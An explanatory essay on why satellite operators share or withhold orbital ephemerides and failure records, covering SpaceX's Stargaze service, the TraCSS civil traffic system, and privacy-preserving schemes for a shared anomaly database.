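SpaceX updates and publishes its ephemerides every hour. In 2026, Starlink satellites encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators, and only about half of these belonged to operators that shared their ephemerides. No global treaty or standard requires operators to share them, as Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, said at a conference in October (UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*). Most of the missing data was for Chinese and Russian satellites, judging by his figures, but some American, European and Japanese operators don't share theirs either.

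Some operators hold back data to protect commercial information, and others cannot get their government's permission to share it, Tesla Mag reports. A schedule of burns might show where a spy satellite will look next, or that a company is moving a satellite to serve a new customer. But radar and optical sensors can detect a burn soon after it happens, so secrecy often protects the plan for only the few hours when other operators most need it.

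Other operators share useless data. SpaceX's report to the FCC describes ephemerides that show satellites in stable circular orbits hitting the ground, and others that state far too little uncertainty. Some operators publish an ephemeris only before a planned burn, or too late for anyone to screen it. SpaceX wants regulators to check the quality of ephemerides, which seems sensible, since a badly wrong one may be worse than none if other satellites' software relies on it.

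Data can also be missing because nobody is clearly responsible for them. On 12 December 2025, a satellite launched on a Chinese rocket passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. Nicolls wrote that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the deployment with existing satellites. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that the encounter happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from its rocket, long after its mission had ended (Thubron (2025), in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has*).

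The rocket had carried nine satellites, including ones for the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nepal, and days later it was still unclear which of them had come close to the Starlink satellite (Pathak, 2025, *Starlink Satellite Faces 200‑Meter Close Call With Chinese Rocket Payload, Says SpaceX*). Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellites, considered the launch company's reply reasonable because launch companies don't usually screen for collisions as late as two days after launch.

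SpaceX's report describes this gap. After launch screening ends, the US military may take between one day and several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and begin screening them. SpaceX releases its satellites at about 300 kilometres, where there is little traffic, arranges temporary catalogue numbers before launch, and uploads ephemerides as soon as it can. A customer on another company's rocket may not be able to choose such a low orbit, but it can still arrange a temporary number and publish an ephemeris, and launch contracts could require both.

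### Who runs the traffic services

Operators have several places to exchange these data, and each requires them to trust whoever runs it. The US military warns operators about possible collisions whether or not they have a data-sharing agreement with it, but it has kept its most accurate catalogue private. In 2009, the large satellite companies Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES founded the Space Data Association, whose members pool ephemerides, planned manoeuvres and contact details. Operators need the contact details to reach each other and agree on who will move.

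The United States also wants a civilian service. A 2018 presidential directive told the Department of Commerce to provide basic safety data without direct user fees. The department's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) sent its first conjunction messages to test users in September 2024. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* gave January 2026 as the date for the full release. However, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the system was still in pilot mode in August 2026, with more than 70 owners and operators taking part.

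The administration asked Congress for $11 million for the office in fiscal year 2027, compared with $52.5 million the year before. The office's director told Congress that work on TraCSS would continue and that the office was considering user fees and a system owned by a contractor, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. Fees would conflict with the 2018 directive. They might also drive away universities and small companies, whose satellites can do as much damage as anyone else's.

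SpaceX has built a free service called Stargaze, which uses the roughly 30,000 star trackers on Starlink satellites to spot passing objects. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened this tracking data to outside operators on 25 August 2026. Operators upload their ephemerides to SpaceX's website, Space-Safety.com, which compares them with one another and with the Stargaze catalogue. The site sends any conjunction messages within a minute and checks how accurate each operator's past predictions were, according to *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026).

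A minute is a great improvement on eight hours. Operators also have to submit their own ephemerides to receive the messages, which gives them a direct reason to share. But Nicolls estimated that Stargaze tracks only about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, and Starlink's *Stargaze* acknowledges that the system doesn't track every object in the public radar catalogues. It can also detect a burn only after the satellite has made it.

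SpaceX also competes with some of the operators that would use the service, and it plans up to 100,000 Starlink satellites and a million more for computing. A dominant company could change the terms later, or favour its own satellites when deciding what counts as a safe distance. If Congress funds it, a public service such as TraCSS would be a useful alternative and an independent check on SpaceX's figures.

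### A shared record of failures

Operators share much less about what goes wrong inside their satellites. In *Satellite Anomalies*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Galvan, Hemenway and colleagues (2014) proposed a central database of anomalies, which range from brief errors in minor equipment to the loss of a satellite. They argued that it would make investigations cheaper and help engineers design better satellites. Existing collections tended to be either widely available but incomplete, or detailed but closed to most people.

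Some simple arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose that ten companies each operate 20 satellites with the same model of reaction wheel. The manufacturer expects 0.5% of the wheels to fail in a year, but each company loses one (illustrative figures):

- One company sees one failure among 20 wheels. Even if the manufacturer is right, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%, so this looks like ordinary bad luck.
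- All ten companies together see ten failures among 200 wheels. If the manufacturer is right, the chance of at least ten is about 1 in 10 million, so the wheel almost certainly has a problem.

No company could discover this from its own records. But Galvan and colleagues found that commercial owners were reluctant to share details because they feared losing customers' confidence and revealing company secrets. Nobody had paid to build and run a central database either.

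One remedy is a trusted third party, such as a government agency, a federally funded research centre or an insurer. Another is secure multiparty computing, a set of cryptographic methods that let companies calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. In a simple version, three companies want to know how many wheels they have lost in total. The true numbers are 2, 0 and 7. Each company splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends the others to its partners:

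| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 14 | −20 | 8 | 2 |
| Company B | −5 | 11 | −6 | 0 |
| Company C | 3 | 9 | −5 | 7 |
| **Sum that each company publishes** | **12** | **0** | **−3** | **9** |

The published sums add up to the correct total of 9, and no company has seen another's number. Real systems choose the parts so that they reveal nothing about the size of the companies' numbers. Any two companies could still work out the third's number by subtracting their own from the total, and the method can't detect a false entry.

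Galvan and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to a published result to hide whether any one record is in the data. For a privacy setting ε, adding or removing one record makes no result more than e^ε times as likely. With ε = 0.5, that factor is 1.65, and a count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. This would hardly affect a total of 900 failures, but it could turn 9 into 6 or 12. Hiding all seven of Company C's failures would take about seven times as much noise, which would make a total of 9 useless. This problem would be common because space fleets are often small and serious faults are rare.

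Both methods work best for counts and other statistics. An engineer who wants to know why a valve stuck needs pressure curves, photographs and an account of what the team tried, which are hard to share without revealing whose valve it was. Galvan and colleagues accept that neither method is a complete solution.

### What exists today

A US government database, *Satellite Anomalies Due to Environment*, holds records from seven countries. Researchers use it to find patterns by season, time of day, satellite type and manufacturer. NOAA (2015), the US weather and ocean agency, showed how faults in its own GOES weather satellites were distributed over the year. The database is useful for studying damage from radiation and electrical charging, but it was not designed to record badly fitting seals or poor decisions by onboard planners.

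At a 2018 meeting on a broader database, participants suggested starting with anomalies that were already public, to show that pooling them was useful (*Summary of Stakeholder Inputs on Development of a Satellite Anomaly Database* (2018)). This would avoid secrecy problems at first, but public records overrepresent failures that were too large to hide. ESA has also published anonymized telemetry for testing anomaly detectors, but engineers can't use it to learn which component failed.

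Companies have made more progress on sharing information about security threats. The Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a non-profit, collects this information from companies and research institutions, and its analysts examine it (Via Satellite's *Inside the Space ISAC Watch Center* (2025)). Companies may find this easier than admitting to a bad design, which is more embarrassing and rarely as urgent. An attack usually has an outside culprit, and a warning can protect the other members the same day.

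### Who benefits, and when

An operator that publishes an ephemeris can benefit within hours, because another satellite may use it to avoid a collision. Both owners would lose a satellite in a crash, so even competitors share an interest in preventing one. A company that reports a failure immediately loses engineers' time and perhaps sales, while most of the benefit goes to other companies that may build a better satellite years later.

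| | Orbital data | Failure records |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most | Both operators in a close approach | Later designers and investigators, often at other companies |
| How soon | Minutes to days | Months to years |
| How long the data stay sensitive | Often only until others detect the burn | Possibly for as long as the design is on sale |
| Can others check them? | Yes, by tracking the satellite | Rarely, without the company's help |

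Even so, about half of the manoeuvring satellites in SpaceX's count belonged to operators that didn't share, so an immediate benefit is not always enough to persuade them. One reason may be that Starlink satellites will dodge anyway. An operator that keeps its plans secret still gets most of the protection, and SpaceX pays for the fuel. Better tracking through Stargaze could further weaken the incentive to share, unless operators that refuse lose something by it.

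SpaceX requires operators to contribute before they receive conjunction messages, which is a good model for sharing failure records. A database could show detailed results only to companies that report their own anomalies, and people who report mistakes could have the legal protections described earlier. The database would also need occasional audits, because a company could otherwise gain access by reporting only trivial faults.

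Galvan and colleagues think insurers could offer incentives to clients who take part in data sharing. Insurers already have reason to collect failure records and keep them confidential. A client might worry that reporting a fault will raise its next premium, so the insurer would have to promise a reporting discount larger than the likely increase. Alternatively, the insurer could publish anonymized, combined figures for each type of component, which would give every client something useful before the insurer asks for more detail.
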